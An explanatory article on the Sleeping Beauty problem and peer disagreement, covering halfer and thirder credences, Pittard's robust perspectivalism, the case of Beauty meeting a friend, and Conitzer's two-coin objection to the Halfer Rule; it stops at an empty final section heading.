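# John Pittard's Sleeping Beauty case and rational disagreement on shared evidence

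## The Sleeping Beauty problem and disagreement between equals

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle in epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief. A woman wakes up knowing how a coin toss works but not what day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Most philosophers who have written about the problem defend either 1/3 or 1/2. In a 2015 chapter, *When Beauties Disagree*, John Pittard connected the puzzle to a separate debate about what two equally competent people should do when they reach different conclusions from the same evidence. He argued that defenders of 1/2 should accept what he called robust perspectivalism, the view that two fully rational people in perfect communication can sometimes be rationally required to disagree.

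Adam Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) gave the puzzle the form that philosophers now discuss. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday and let her sleep through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on both days, and in between they give her a drug that makes her forget the Monday waking, so a Tuesday waking seems to her exactly like a Monday one. Beauty knows all this in advance and reasons perfectly. The puzzle is what credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) she should have in Heads when she wakes.

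The problem is difficult because Beauty is uncertain both about how the coin landed, which is a fact about what the world is like, and about what day it is, which is a matter of where she stands within the world. Philosophers call beliefs of the second kind self-locating beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates the idea with John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed from the start that somebody was making a mess, but he stopped to see to his own cart only when he came to believe that he himself was making it. *Too clever by halving* (Button, Rothschild and Spectre, 2024) sets out Beauty's case as two ways the world might be (Heads and Tails) but three positions she might occupy: Heads-Monday, Tails-Monday and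 Tails-Tuesday.

### One half or one third

Halfers hold that Beauty, on waking, should have credence 1/2 in Heads. They argue that her credence was 1/2 on Sunday, because she knew the coin was fair, and that she also knew she would wake at least once however it landed. Waking therefore doesn't let her rule out any way the world might be that she hadn't already ruled out, so she has no reason to change her credence. David Lewis defended this answer in a 2001 reply to Elga. He assigned 1/2 to Heads-Monday and 1/4 each to Tails-Monday and Tails-Tuesday, since nothing in Beauty's experience could favour one Tails waking over the other.

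Halfers can also appeal to Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. According to this principle, if you are certain that you will have a particular credence tomorrow, and that you will neither learn anything nor suffer any mental mishap before then, you should have that credence today. A Beauty whose credence is 1/2 on Sunday, and who knows it will be 1/3 on Monday, seems to violate the principle. Elga agrees that she violates it and concludes that the principle is false.

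A thirder holds that Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/3. One quick argument for this is that if the researchers repeat the experiment a thousand times, about 500 wakings will follow heads and about 1,000 will follow tails, so about a third of all wakings will follow heads. But a count over many trials may not settle what to think in a single trial. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Bostrom (2007) develops a position on which Beauty's credence is 1/2 if the researchers run the experiment once, 5/12 if they run it twice and she cannot tell the runs apart, and close to 1/3 if they run it thousands of times. A halfer who holds this position can accept the count and still say 1/2 in the original case.

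Elga's main argument does not depend on repetition. It compares the three positions in pairs:

1. Suppose Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails. She would then be in Tails-Monday or Tails-Tuesday, which feel the same and belong to the same world, so she should think them equally likely. Her credences in the two must therefore be equal already.
2. Suppose instead she learned that it was Monday. The researchers have to wake her on Monday in any case, so they may as well toss the coin on Monday night. She would then be considering a fair coin that nobody had yet tossed, and her credence in Heads should be 1/2. So Heads-Monday and Tails-Monday must be equal as well.

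All three credences are equal, they add up to 1, and each is therefore 1/3.

Halfers argue that Beauty has learned nothing on waking. Elga concedes that waking gives her no new information about what the world is like, but he thinks the day has become relevant to her credence in Heads. If it is Monday, that credence should be 1/2, and if it is Tuesday, it should be 0. On his view she should give 2/3 to Monday and 1/3 to Tuesday, so her overall credence in Heads is the weighted average, (2/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 0) = 1/3. This explains how a thirder's credence can change without new information of the usual kind, but it relies on the 1/2 for Monday, which Lewis denied.

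### What Beauty should think on learning that it is Monday

Suppose the researchers tell Beauty, some time after she wakes, that it is Monday. The usual way to take in new evidence is conditionalization: set the credence of every excluded possibility to zero and scale up the rest, keeping their proportions, until they add up to 1. For someone with Lewis's credences the news removes Tails-Tuesday and leaves Heads-Monday at 1/2 and Tails-Monday at 1/4. Heads is now twice as likely as Tails:

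P(Heads | Monday) = (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

A Lewisian halfer accepts this result. Lewis's own explanation was that Beauty has gained evidence about the future, namely that she is not in it yet. Few people have found that comfortable. The coin may still be in the researcher's pocket, everybody agrees that it is fair, and Beauty is supposed to favour heads by two to one. Bostrom makes the discomfort worse by raising the number of wakings. If tails means a million further wakings after Monday, a Lewisian halfer who learns that it is Monday must have credence 1,000,001/1,000,002 in Heads. (Thirders have an awkward number of their own in this version: before she learns the date, their Beauty has credence 1/1,000,002 in Heads.)

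Another problem involves betting. *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer, 2015) credits it to Kai Draper and Joel Pust. On Sunday, when her credence in tails is 1/2, Beauty should be willing to pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin lands tails. On Monday, once she knows the date, she should be willing to pay 66 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it lands heads. If she buys both, she spends $1.16 and collects exactly one dollar however the coin lands.

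A double halfer avoids all this by holding that Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/2 when she wakes and should stay at 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. This seems to contradict the calculation above, so double halfers have to explain why that calculation does not apply, and they have given different reasons.

Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, observes that ordinary conditionalization does not suit beliefs about the time because it makes certainty permanent. A person who looks at a reliable clock and becomes certain that it is nine o'clock would have to remain certain of it a minute later. Under Meacham's replacement rule, Beauty first sets her credences in the possible worlds, considering only which worlds her evidence rules out, and then divides each world's credence among the positions she might occupy in it. Learning that it is Monday rules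 out Tails-Tuesday but not the Tails world, so Tails keeps its credence of 1/2, all of which now goes to Tails-Monday.

Bostrom accepts 2/3 as a conditional credence but denies that Beauty should adopt it when she hears the news. By then she knows she is at a later stage of her life than when she wondered what day it was, so she has not simply learned that one of her three earlier possibilities is false. Such a small shift in position usually makes no difference, but Bostrom claims that here it does. His account is formally consistent with conditionalization, though readers who are not already looking for a way to keep her credence at 1/2 both before and after the news may find the distinction too fine to support that conclusion.

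| | Heads-Monday | Tails-Monday | Tails-Tuesday | Heads, after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The first stage of Meacham's procedure, taken as a general recipe, is what philosophers following Rachael Briggs call the Halfer Rule. As Conitzer states it, the rule sets the probability of each possible world that the evidence rules out to zero, then rescales the others so that they add up to 1 in their old proportions. A world survives if it contains at least one position that fits the evidence, however many it contains. The original problem has two worlds, each with probability 1/2. Beauty wakes on Monday in both, so neither waking nor learning that it is Monday rules out either world, and Heads stays at 1/2 throughout. A thirder would weight each world by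 its number of possible wakings before rescaling, which gives Heads 1/3 on waking and 1/2 once Beauty knows it is Monday. The Halfer Rule thus gives the double halfer's numbers here, but a double halfer need not follow it in every other case. Conitzer states the rule in order to attack it with an example involving two coins.

The dispute continues. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, counts thirders as the majority among published positions and offers a new argument against Lewis. In this argument, Beauty has a lucid dream on both mornings, before any waking. She knows that she is dreaming and that it is Monday or Tuesday, and since she would have the dream however the coin fell, her credence in Heads is 1/2. Part of that credence is in Heads-Tuesday. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out Heads-Tuesday but neither of the Tails possibilities, so her credence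 in Heads must fall below 1/2. If she had given 1/4 to each combination of day and outcome, it falls to 1/3. The argument works against Lewisian halfers because they accept conditionalization on evidence about the date. It is less effective against double halfers, who do not.

A Lewisian could reply that a Beauty who dreams is in a different situation from one who does not. Ackermans argues that this reply means giving up evidentialism, the view that evidence alone fixes which credences are rational. In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, Schwarz (2025) defends 1/2 and is willing to give up evidentialism. Schwarz argues that Beauty will wake with credence 1/2 if she revises her beliefs in the way that makes them most accurate on average, but grants that her evidence on Monday morning, by itself, supports 1/3.

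### When equals disagree

The question of how far evidence settles what a person should believe is also central to the debate about disagreement. Suppose six friends agree to add a 15 per cent tip to a $240 dinner bill and split the total equally. Two of them, who are equally good at mental arithmetic and have seen the same bill, each work out the share. One gets $46 and the other gets $48. What should each of them now believe about the share?

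The two diners are epistemic peers. In *Disagreement*, Feldman and Warfield (2010) define peers as people who share all their evidence and are equal in the abilities and dispositions that matter for interpreting it. Peers need not be experts. Feldman and Warfield admit that exact equality is rare in real life, and they set aside cases in which one person has a special reason to think the other was distracted or careless. Without some such restriction, the answer would be too easy, because nobody need defer to a peer who was not paying attention.

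On a conciliatory view, each diner should move towards the other's answer. The one who got $46 should become much less sure of it, perhaps to the point of thinking $48 just as likely, and should do the sum again. It seems overconfident for her to treat the disagreement itself as proof that her friend made a mistake, since her friend can reason in the same way about her, and before they compared answers she would have said they were equally likely to make one.

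On a steadfast view, a person may at least sometimes keep her belief although a peer rejects it. Hardly anyone recommends this in the restaurant case, but the view is more attractive for religion, politics or philosophy, where giving equal weight to every competent opponent would leave people with few convictions. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly considers two people who have been through all the same evidence and arguments. He defends the Total Evidence View, on which what they should believe depends on all their evidence. This includes both the fact that a peer disagrees and the original evidence, which still counts when somebody misreads it. The diner who calculated correctly may therefore have better grounds than the one who did not. Even some philosophers with conciliatory leanings want limits. Elga, who also defends 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty, argues that a policy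 of always conciliating becomes incoherent when applied to disagreements about that policy, and he exempts the topic of disagreement itself.

Whether both peers can rationally keep their views depends on whether one body of evidence can support more than one rational attitude. Feldman and Warfield describe the uniqueness thesis, which holds that a body of evidence justifies exactly one attitude to any given proposition. If it is true, peers with the same evidence cannot both be justified in holding competing beliefs. Permissivists reject it. Richard Pettigrew, for example, holds that rational people may differ in their attitudes to epistemic risk, which is roughly how willing they are to risk being badly wrong for a chance of being very nearly right. They may then start with different prior credences and end with different credences, even though they have the same evidence.

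A context is permissive if the evidence allows several rational credences, and nonpermissive if it allows only one. Some situations leave little room for such variation, whatever the answer to the general question. The restaurant bill has one correct answer, and a difference in temperament would not make $48 a reasonable result. The Sleeping Beauty problem looks similar. Beauty knows the chance of heads and every rule of the experiment, and both halfers and thirders argue as though only one credence is rational for her.

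Conciliatory and steadfast philosophers can agree that, in a nonpermissive context, two fully rational people who have told each other everything relevant should have the same credence, because they share the same evidence and it allows only one. If two people still disagree after sharing all their evidence, at least one of them has made a mistake. The philosophers differ over how a person should respond when she cannot tell who made it. Writers on Sleeping Beauty have also usually supposed that the right credence for Beauty should be right for any rational person who shares all her evidence.

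## Pittard's case: two awakened people meet and disagree

Pittard's chapter challenges this assumption. Pittard teaches philosophy of religion at Yale Divinity School, and much of his work concerns what people should believe when informed, intelligent opponents disagree. *When Beauties Disagree* applies that question to a variant of the Sleeping Beauty experiment with more than one participant. According to Conitzer, Pittard's interpretation of the halfer view gives two participants different credences even though they have the same information and can communicate without restriction.

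Pittard seems to accept this disagreement as a consequence of the halfer view and to keep the view. Winkler, in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy* (2017), calls him "a halfer himself", and the subtitle of Pittard's chapter is *Why Halfers Should Affirm Robust Perspectivalism*. In an abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their publications, Pittard calls a situation that requires disagreement of this kind a robustly perspectival context. He grants that the possibility of such contexts makes rationality depend on perspective in a "rather extreme and surprising way".

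Winkler explains that perspectivalism is "robust" in the sense that it allows two people to disagree rationally while each gives the other's argument the same weight as her own. In Pittard's variant the two arguments are identical, so neither person could claim to have the better one.

### The principle that halfers must give up

Pittard presents his variant as a conflict between the halfer view and a principle about disagreement that he calls extremely plausible. According to this principle, in a nonpermissive context, you should weight another person's view in proportion to how strong you judge their epistemic position on the disputed question to be.

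In the restaurant, the two diners should therefore give both answers equal weight. If one of them had drunk most of the wine, both could reasonably give his answer less weight. The principle rules out giving a view extra weight simply because it is your own. Some steadfast philosophers could accept this. Kelly, for example, could say that the diner who did the sum correctly is in the stronger position. The principle is also easier to accept because it applies only in nonpermissive contexts, so permissivists can still say what they like about cases in which the evidence allows several answers.

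Put in steps, the conflict is as follows:

1. Two fully rational people have told each other everything they can, and each knows that the other is as well placed as she is to judge the disputed question.
2. The context is nonpermissive, so each of them has only one rational credence available.
3. If the halfer view is correct, the rational credence for one of them differs from the rational credence for the other.
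4. In a nonpermissive context, people should weight each other's views in proportion to the strength of each person's epistemic position.
5. Two equally well-placed people who follow that principle will end up with the same credence.

Steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 imply that the two people should agree, but a halfer who accepts step 3 has to say they should not. Robust perspectivalists deny step 4. A thirder can accept all five steps and conclude that the halfer view is false.

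Step 5 is the least controversial. If one person has credence 1/2 and the other has 1/3, and each gives the two views equal weight by averaging them, both arrive at 5/12. Another method of combining the views might produce a different number, but it would be the same for both people. The example also suggests why a halfer might resist. Two people who were each certain of having reasoned correctly would be abandoning good calculations for a figure that neither the halfer's reasoning nor the thirder's supports.

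The conflict also arises without the principle, because rational people should agree if they share evidence that allows only one credence. A robust perspectivalist who grants that the two people share their evidence must therefore say that what a body of evidence supports can depend on who has it. A halfer who wants to avoid this conclusion could question whether the evidence is the same, or look for a form of halfing that makes step 3 false. Conitzer notes that the Halfer Rule does not produce the disagreement in Pittard's example.

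### A meeting between Beauty and a friend

A simpler case, from a reader's comment on *Sleeping Beauty*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, shows how a disagreement of this kind could arise. It is less symmetrical than Pittard's variant because its two people have different roles and reason differently. The version below swaps heads and tails to match Elga's.

Beauty goes through the original experiment. The researchers also wake a friend of hers exactly once, on Monday or Tuesday, and toss a second fair coin to choose the day. If both are awake on the same day, they meet and can talk for as long as they like. Both know all the rules, and neither knows what day it is. (This last condition matters. A friend who knew it was Tuesday would be certain of tails as soon as he saw her.)

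The two coins can land in four ways, each with probability 1/4:

| Beauty's coin | Friend's day | On Monday | On Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Monday | They meet | Both sleep |
| Heads | Tuesday | Beauty is awake alone | The friend is awake alone |
| Tails | Monday | They meet | Beauty is awake alone |
| Tails | Tuesday | Beauty is awake alone | They meet |

Suppose they meet. The friend has an ordinary problem in probability. He was going to wake once whatever happened, so waking gave him no reason to favour heads or tails. Then he found Beauty awake. If the coin landed heads, he had only a 1/2 chance of finding her awake, because he might have woken on the Tuesday she slept through. If it landed tails, he was certain to find her awake. The meeting therefore favours tails:

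P(Heads | meeting) = (1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

The table gives the same answer. Three of its four rows contain a meeting, and one of those three is a heads row.

If Beauty is a Lewisian halfer, she begins with credence 1/2 in Heads-Monday and 1/4 in each of the two Tails positions. She asks how likely it was, in each position, that her friend would be awake today. The answer is always 1/2, since the second coin is fair and has nothing to do with the first. Seeing him halves all three numbers and leaves their proportions unchanged:

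P(Heads | friend awake today) = (1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2) = 1/2.

Her credence would also have stayed at 1/2 if she had woken and found him asleep. So they are in the same room, discussing the same coin toss, but his credence in Heads is 1/3 and hers is 1/2.

If Beauty is a thirder, she treats the meeting exactly as the Lewisian does. It was equally likely in each of her three positions, so it does not change her credence. But she began with a credence of 1/3 in each position, so her credence in Heads stays at 1/3. Her friend agrees, having lowered his credence from 1/2 to 1/3 when he saw her.

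The Lewisian and the friend also disagree about the date. Two of the three meetings in the table fall on a Monday, so the friend gives Monday 2/3, while the Lewisian gives it 3/4. *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time* supports her figure with an analogy. If a person on Sunday gives credence 3/4 to waking at 2 a.m. and 1/4 to waking at 3 a.m., and she wakes with no relevant new evidence, she should give 3/4 to its being 2 a.m. Beauty should likewise give 3/4 to Monday. Even if this is right, she and her friend would still disagree about the coin if they learned that it was Monday, since he would move to 1/2 in Heads and she would move to 2/3. They would agree only if they learned that it was Tuesday, because both would then be certain of Tails.

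The difference between 1/2 and 1/3 may seem small enough to live with, but a longer experiment makes it larger. Suppose that Beauty wakes only on the first day if the coin lands heads, and on each of 99 days if it lands tails. The researchers wake her friend on one of the 99 days, chosen at random. He had a 1/99 chance of meeting her on heads and was certain to meet her on tails, so when they meet his credence in Heads is 1/100. Hers is still 1/2, because the chance that he would be awake on any particular day was 1/99 however her coin fell. He is almost certain that the coin landed tails, she thinks it as likely as not, and neither has anything to tell the other that would help. (A thirder Beauty would agree with him, though she would have been at 1/100 before meeting anybody.)

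### Why talking does not help

In ordinary disagreements, people who keep talking can hope to find a fact that one of them lacked or a mistake in one person's reasoning, but Beauty and her friend have no such fact or mistake to find.

He can point out that a meeting was certain on tails and had only an even chance on heads. She accepts both figures, but replies that tails guaranteed only that he would meet her during one of her two wakings. She wants to know what to infer from his being here during this particular waking, and the chance of that was 1/2 whether the coin landed heads or tails. He can agree that this describes her situation, but it gives him no reason to change his credence, because he can identify this waking only as the one during which he found her. If the coin had landed tails and he had woken on the other day, he would still have met her and reasoned in the same way.

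In *Perspective Reasoning and the Solution to the Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Gao (2018) defends the disagreement on these grounds, using a version that replaces memory loss with cloning. An alien puts you to sleep and tosses a fair coin. On heads it does nothing to you, and on tails it puts a perfect copy of you, memories included, in an identical second room. Your friend, whom the alien never copies, then picks one of the two rooms at random and finds you in it. On heads she might have found the room empty, so finding you lowers her credence in Heads to 1/3. You knew you would wake up somewhere, and she had an even chance of picking your room in either case, so as a halfer you stay at 1/2.

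According to Gao, your friend knows only that the room she chose has somebody in it, while you also know that the person is you. You can't pass this knowledge on, because if you tell her "this is me", your copy, if there is one, could tell her the same thing just as truthfully. Gao concludes that each of you can endorse the other's reasoning and still keep your own answer. This appears to conflict with Robert Aumann's theorem that people who start from the same probabilities cannot disagree if their present credences are common knowledge between them. Gao still thinks the disagreement is legitimate, because the two of you interpret the meeting differently and one of the interpretations can't be communicated.

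This explains why talking doesn't resolve the disagreement, but it doesn't fully explain why they disagree. A thirder Beauty also knows that she herself is awake now and can't convey this to her friend, yet she agrees with him. The private knowledge that Gao describes keeps a halfer from changing her credence when she meets her friend, but their disagreement also depends on the credence of 1/2 that she had before they met. Halfers and thirders were arguing about that credence before anyone added a friend to the case.

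The two people take different facts into account, but each gives a credence in the same proposition, that the coin landed heads. So the LessWrong post's claim that they are in effect answering different questions does not remove the disagreement either.

Gao also offers a defence based on frequencies, arguing that a participant should count only what happens in her own continuing experience. This is a reply to the objection that a plain count of meetings favours the friend. If the researchers ran the two-day experiment 400 times, they could expect about 300 meetings, about 100 of them after heads. Beauty is present at every meeting, so this count seems to apply to her too. In the cloning case, Gao's rule gives a different count for each person. Suppose you repeatedly went to sleep, were perhaps copied, woke up and learned how the coin landed. After 1,000 rounds you would have seen about 500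 heads and 500 tails, and you would have met your friend about 500 times, equally often after each. Over the same tosses she would have found somebody in the room about 750 times, because she would also have met your copy about 250 times after tails. Heads would therefore have come up in about 1/2 of your meetings and 1/3 of hers.

The arithmetic is correct and gives the halfer's 1/2 a meaning as a frequency, but it is a weaker argument for preferring that frequency. A participant who doesn't know whether she is the original or the copy has some reason to count the meetings of both, which leads back to 1/3. The method is also awkward to apply to Beauty herself. Her memory loss would interrupt the continuing experience, so Gao has to fit each repetition into the time left before the next erasure, making the experiments ever shorter within the original two days.

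Gao is a double halfer rather than a Lewisian, so the disagreement does not depend on Lewis's view of what Beauty should think when she learns that it is Monday. It depends on whether a halfer treats the meeting as evidence about this particular waking or only as evidence that a meeting occurs at some point in the experiment. If she treats it as evidence about this waking, she stays at 1/2. Under the Halfer Rule, she treats it only as evidence that a meeting occurs at some point, and she moves to 1/3.

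### Why a halfer might accept the result

Conitzer reports that Pittard derives the credences in his variant from an evidential selection procedure, not from the bare intuition that Beauty learns nothing. Such a procedure is an assumption about how a person came to have her evidence. These assumptions matter in ordinary cases too. When someone shows you a red ball from an urn, you learn more about the urn's contents if she drew the ball at random than if she searched for a red one. Conitzer describes a similar procedure for halfers, in which Beauty treats her present waking as a random draw from the wakings she actually has.

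That procedure reproduces both answers in the meeting with the friend. In the heads row where they meet, Beauty has only one waking, so a random draw is certain to produce a waking with her friend in it. In the heads row where they miss each other, it cannot. In each tails row she has two wakings and he is present for one, so the chance is 1/2. Weighting the rows by their probability of 1/4 gives

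P(Heads | friend present) = 1/4 ÷ (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2.

The friend can apply the same procedure to himself. He wakes exactly once in every row, and in three of the four rows he is certain to meet Beauty when he does, so he gets 1/4 ÷ 3/4 = 1/3. Both have applied the procedure correctly. They get different results because each samples from his or her own wakings, and only Beauty's number of wakings depends on the coin.

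A halfer who finds the rule convincing thus has a reason to accept the disagreement. If she moved to 1/3 to match her friend, she would be abandoning the credence her own rule requires to accommodate someone who, by that rule, is in a different position. Pittard's defence, as Conitzer describes it, is the fairly cautious claim that it may be reasonable to regard the case as a robustly perspectival context. A thirder can still argue from the disagreement to the conclusion that the rule is wrong. Katja Grace, whom Gao cites, used a disagreement of this kind as evidence against the halfer's way of reasoning. The choice between these arguments depends on whether one is more confident of the rule or of the principle about weighting other people's views, and a reader with no prior attachment to 1/2 has little reason to favour the rule.

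Pittard's other work suggests that he does not give up the principle out of a general dislike of conciliation. His publications on PhilPeople include an attempt to answer the charge that conciliationism defeats itself, and a 2019 book on religious disagreement that opposes "strong" conciliationists, who demand rigorous impartiality between one's own view and those of one's peers. Robust perspectivalism also limits impartiality, in a case where neither person is biased, careless or badly informed.

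Robust perspectivalism differs from ordinary permissivism, which also lets rational people disagree on shared evidence but doesn't require them to. If Pettigrew is right about epistemic risk, a cautious person and a bold one may settle on different credences, but two equally cautious people could agree, and neither temperament would be irrational. On the halfer's account, Beauty would be irrational to adopt 1/3 and her friend would be irrational to adopt 1/2, even if they had the same temperament and the same initial probabilities for both coins.

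The view also differs from the usual defence of steadfastness. A steadfast person normally supposes that her peer has made a mistake, even if she can't identify it. Beauty instead thinks her friend's credence is exactly the one he should have, and he thinks the same of hers.

Conitzer compares this with Caspar Hare's work on perspectival realism. Hare imagines two people who each take themselves to be "the one with present experiences", and he concludes that each should grant that the other is correct from the other's point of view. Beauty and her friend regard each other in a similar way, but anyone who saw the coin could settle a bet between Pittard's participants, whereas no neutral judge could settle which of Hare's two people has the present experiences. Conitzer also points out that an outsider could make money from the difference in the participants' credences.

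## Conitzer's two-coin case: can halfers avoid the disagreement?

The Halfer Rule is the obvious candidate for a version of halfing on which Beauty and her friend agree. They fail to meet in only one of the four equally likely worlds, the one in which the coin lands heads and the friend wakes on Tuesday. When they do meet, Beauty rules out that world and rescales the other three to 1/3 each. One of the three is a heads world, so her credence in Heads becomes 1/3, the same as her friend's.

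If Beauty wakes alone instead, her credence in Heads is also 1/3. She wakes alone at some point in three of the four worlds. The exception is the world in which the coin lands heads and the friend wakes on Monday, because Beauty's only waking there is the one they share. Finding herself alone rules out that world and leaves her with credence 1/3. So if she wakes with her eyes shut, the rule gives her credence 1/2 in Heads, and she already knows that opening them will lower it to 1/3 whatever she sees.

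Dorr, in *A challenge for halfers*, describes the same oddity using the weather. Beauty's room has a skylight, and on any day the weather is in one of n equally likely states, independent of the coin and of the other day's weather. If the coin lands heads, she has a 1/n chance of waking to some particular weather, say drizzle. If it lands tails she has two chances, and the probability of at least one drizzly waking is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)², or (2n − 1)/n². A Beauty who updates only on the fact that she wakes to drizzle at least once gets

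P(Heads | at least one drizzly waking) = (1/n) ÷ (1/n + (2n − 1)/n²) = n/(3n − 1).

Her credence is 1/2 with one possible state of the weather, 2/5 with two, and 10/29 with ten, and it approaches 1/3 as the number of states grows. The friend brings it all the way down to 1/3 because he is awake on exactly one of the two days, whereas the weather can be the same on both. Sunshine would lower her credence just as much as drizzle. Dorr finds it absurd that she should keep her credence at 1/2 until she looks up, even though she knows that any weather will justify a lower figure.

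Other things she might notice, such as traffic noise, the shadows on the ceiling or her own hunger, would have the same effect as the weather, so the rule would give 1/2 only to a Beauty who knew in advance that her wakings would be exactly alike. In any realistic experiment, a halfer who adopts the rule to agree with the friend ends up very close to the thirder's answer.

Pittard rejects the Halfer Rule for a similar reason. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) reports Pittard's view of Technicolor Beauty, a case by Michael Titelbaum. In this case, Beauty sees a red piece of paper on one day and a blue piece on the other, and a second coin decides the order. Under the Halfer Rule, her credence in Heads becomes 1/3 when she sees either colour. Pittard objects to this result and suggests that halfers should find an interpretation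 of their view that keeps her credence at 1/2.

### Two coins and two wakings

A halfer could accept all this and say that details like the weather are, surprisingly, evidence about the coin. This reply is harder to accept in Conitzer's example, because Beauty wakes the same number of times however the coins land.

On Sunday the researchers toss two fair coins. They wake Beauty on Monday, show her how coin one landed, and then erase her memory of this. On Tuesday they wake her again and show her how coin two landed. She can't tell the coins apart, so she can't work out what day it is from the coin she sees.

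| | Both heads (1/4) | Heads, then tails (1/4) | Tails, then heads (1/4) | Both tails (1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | sees heads | sees heads | sees tails | sees tails |
| Tuesday | sees heads | sees tails | sees heads | sees tails |

Beauty wakes and sees heads. How confident should she be that the two coins landed the same way?

After Beauty sees one coin, it seems that her credence that the two coins match should be 1/2. That was the right credence on Sunday, and seeing how one fair coin landed gives her no evidence about whether the other matches it. (This depends on the coins being fair. If each had a 2/3 chance of heads, seeing tails would be evidence against a match.) Under the Halfer Rule, however, if she sees heads, she rules out only the world with two tails. The coins match in one of the three remaining worlds, so her credence in a match is 1/3. If she sees tails, she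 rules out only the world with two heads, and her credence is again 1/3.

A more familiar puzzle helps explain the error. If somebody tosses two coins out of your sight and truthfully answers yes when you ask whether at least one landed heads, the chance that they match is 1/3. If she instead picks one of the coins at random and shows you that it landed heads, the chance is 1/2. Beauty has seen a particular coin, today's, but under the Halfer Rule she can use only the fact that she sees heads on at least one of the two days. A thirder avoids this mistake by counting wakings. Beauty sees heads in four of the wakings in the table, and both coins landed heads in two of those four, so the thirder's answer is 1/2.

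### Predictable changes of mind

Conitzer's main charge is that the rule violates van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which in symbols is

P(A today | my credence in A tomorrow will be r) = r.

In the two-coin case, a Beauty who follows the Halfer Rule is certain on Sunday that she will wake with credence 1/3 that the coins match. Yet her Sunday credence that they match is 1/2, as it must be with two fair coins.

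Thirders also seem to violate the principle in the original problem, but Conitzer thinks this is less serious. The supposed violation concerns Monday alone, but Beauty can't tell Monday from Tuesday, and she may be asleep on Tuesday. If she could notice while asleep that nobody had woken her, she would be certain of heads. If that certainty counts as a credence of 1, the thirder's credence averaged over both days and both outcomes is exactly 1/2. Averaging can't help the Halfer Rule in the two-coin case, because Beauty wakes on both days and has credence 1/3 each time.

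The problem gets worse if the researchers tell Beauty what day it is a few minutes after showing her the coin. If she saw heads and learns it is Monday, two possibilities remain, heads-heads and heads-tails, and her credence in a match rises to 1/2. The same happens if she learns it is Tuesday. So during those few minutes she has credence 1/3 while knowing that either announcement will raise it to 1/2. She stays awake in between, and nobody alters her memory.

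Some predictable changes of mind are excusable. In Frank Arntzenius's Shangri La example, a traveller knows how a coin landed because of what he is now experiencing, but he also knows that he will later be unsure, because if the coin had landed the other way he would have acquired false memories of the same experience. He will lose information, whereas Beauty loses none between seeing the coin and hearing the date, so she does not have the same excuse. The objection is especially awkward for halfers because the Reflection Principle is one of their main reasons for answering 1/2.

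### A waking drawn at random

Conitzer next uses a variant of the experiment to consider what else a halfer might adopt. The researchers wake Beauty only on days when that day's coin has landed heads, so when she wakes, she knows that the coins didn't both land tails. Conitzer argues that halfers should give 1/3 to each of the other three worlds, because the only reason to favour the world with two heads is that it contains more wakings, which is a thirder's reason. This version differs from the original only in what happens on tails days, and Beauty can tell that today isn't one. If that difference doesn't matter, halfers must give 1/3 in the original two-coin case too.

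They therefore need a rule on which it does make a difference. Random selection, which treats the present waking as a draw from the actual ones, is such a rule. In the two-coin case, a draw from the world with two heads is certain to show heads, while a draw from either mixed world shows heads half the time:

P(both heads | sees heads) = (1 × 1/4) ÷ (1 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 1/2.

In the version where every waking shows heads, all three chances are 1, so the answer is 1/3. The procedure gives a halfer the right answer in both versions.

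Conitzer observes that random selection also brings back the disagreement in Pittard's own scenario. The calculation above is the same one that kept Beauty at 1/2 when she met her friend. A halfer can use the Halfer Rule to agree with the friend, or random selection to give the sensible answer about two coins, but neither rule does both.

A halfer can get similar results without believing that wakings are drawn at random. Schwarz does so with an argument about accuracy, which averages over Beauty's wakings when there might be more than one. He notes that this keeps her credence at 1/2 in Technicolor Beauty. The meeting has the same structure, with the friend's presence or absence in place of the coloured paper, so Schwarz's Beauty would also disagree with her friend. Schwarz supports averaging partly by appeal to Reflection, so the principle Conitzer uses against one kind of halfer is also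 part of the case for a halfer view that implies Pittard's result.

Random selection raises its own problem for halfers, which a case by Button and colleagues helps to show. If the coin lands tails, Beauty wakes on both days. If it lands heads, she wakes on only one day, determined by a second coin toss. Suppose the researchers tell her that it is Monday. She was certain to be awake on Monday if the coin landed tails and had an even chance of it if the coin landed heads, so Button and colleagues conclude by ordinary probability that her credence in Heads should be 1/3. The same reasoning applies if she is told that it is Tuesday. They add what they call the Epistemological Sure-Thing Principle, which says that if a person would have the same credence whatever the answer to some question, she should have that credence before she knows the answer. By this principle, Beauty's credence in Heads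 should be 1/3 even when she doesn't know the day.

A follower of the Halfer Rule changes her credence in Heads to 1/3 on hearing either day, so she has to reject the principle. A halfer who uses random selection stays at 1/2 and can keep the principle. But she must explain why learning that she is awake on Monday leaves her credence in Heads at 1/2, when on Sunday her credence in Heads conditional on being awake on Monday was 1/3.

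### Betting at the meeting

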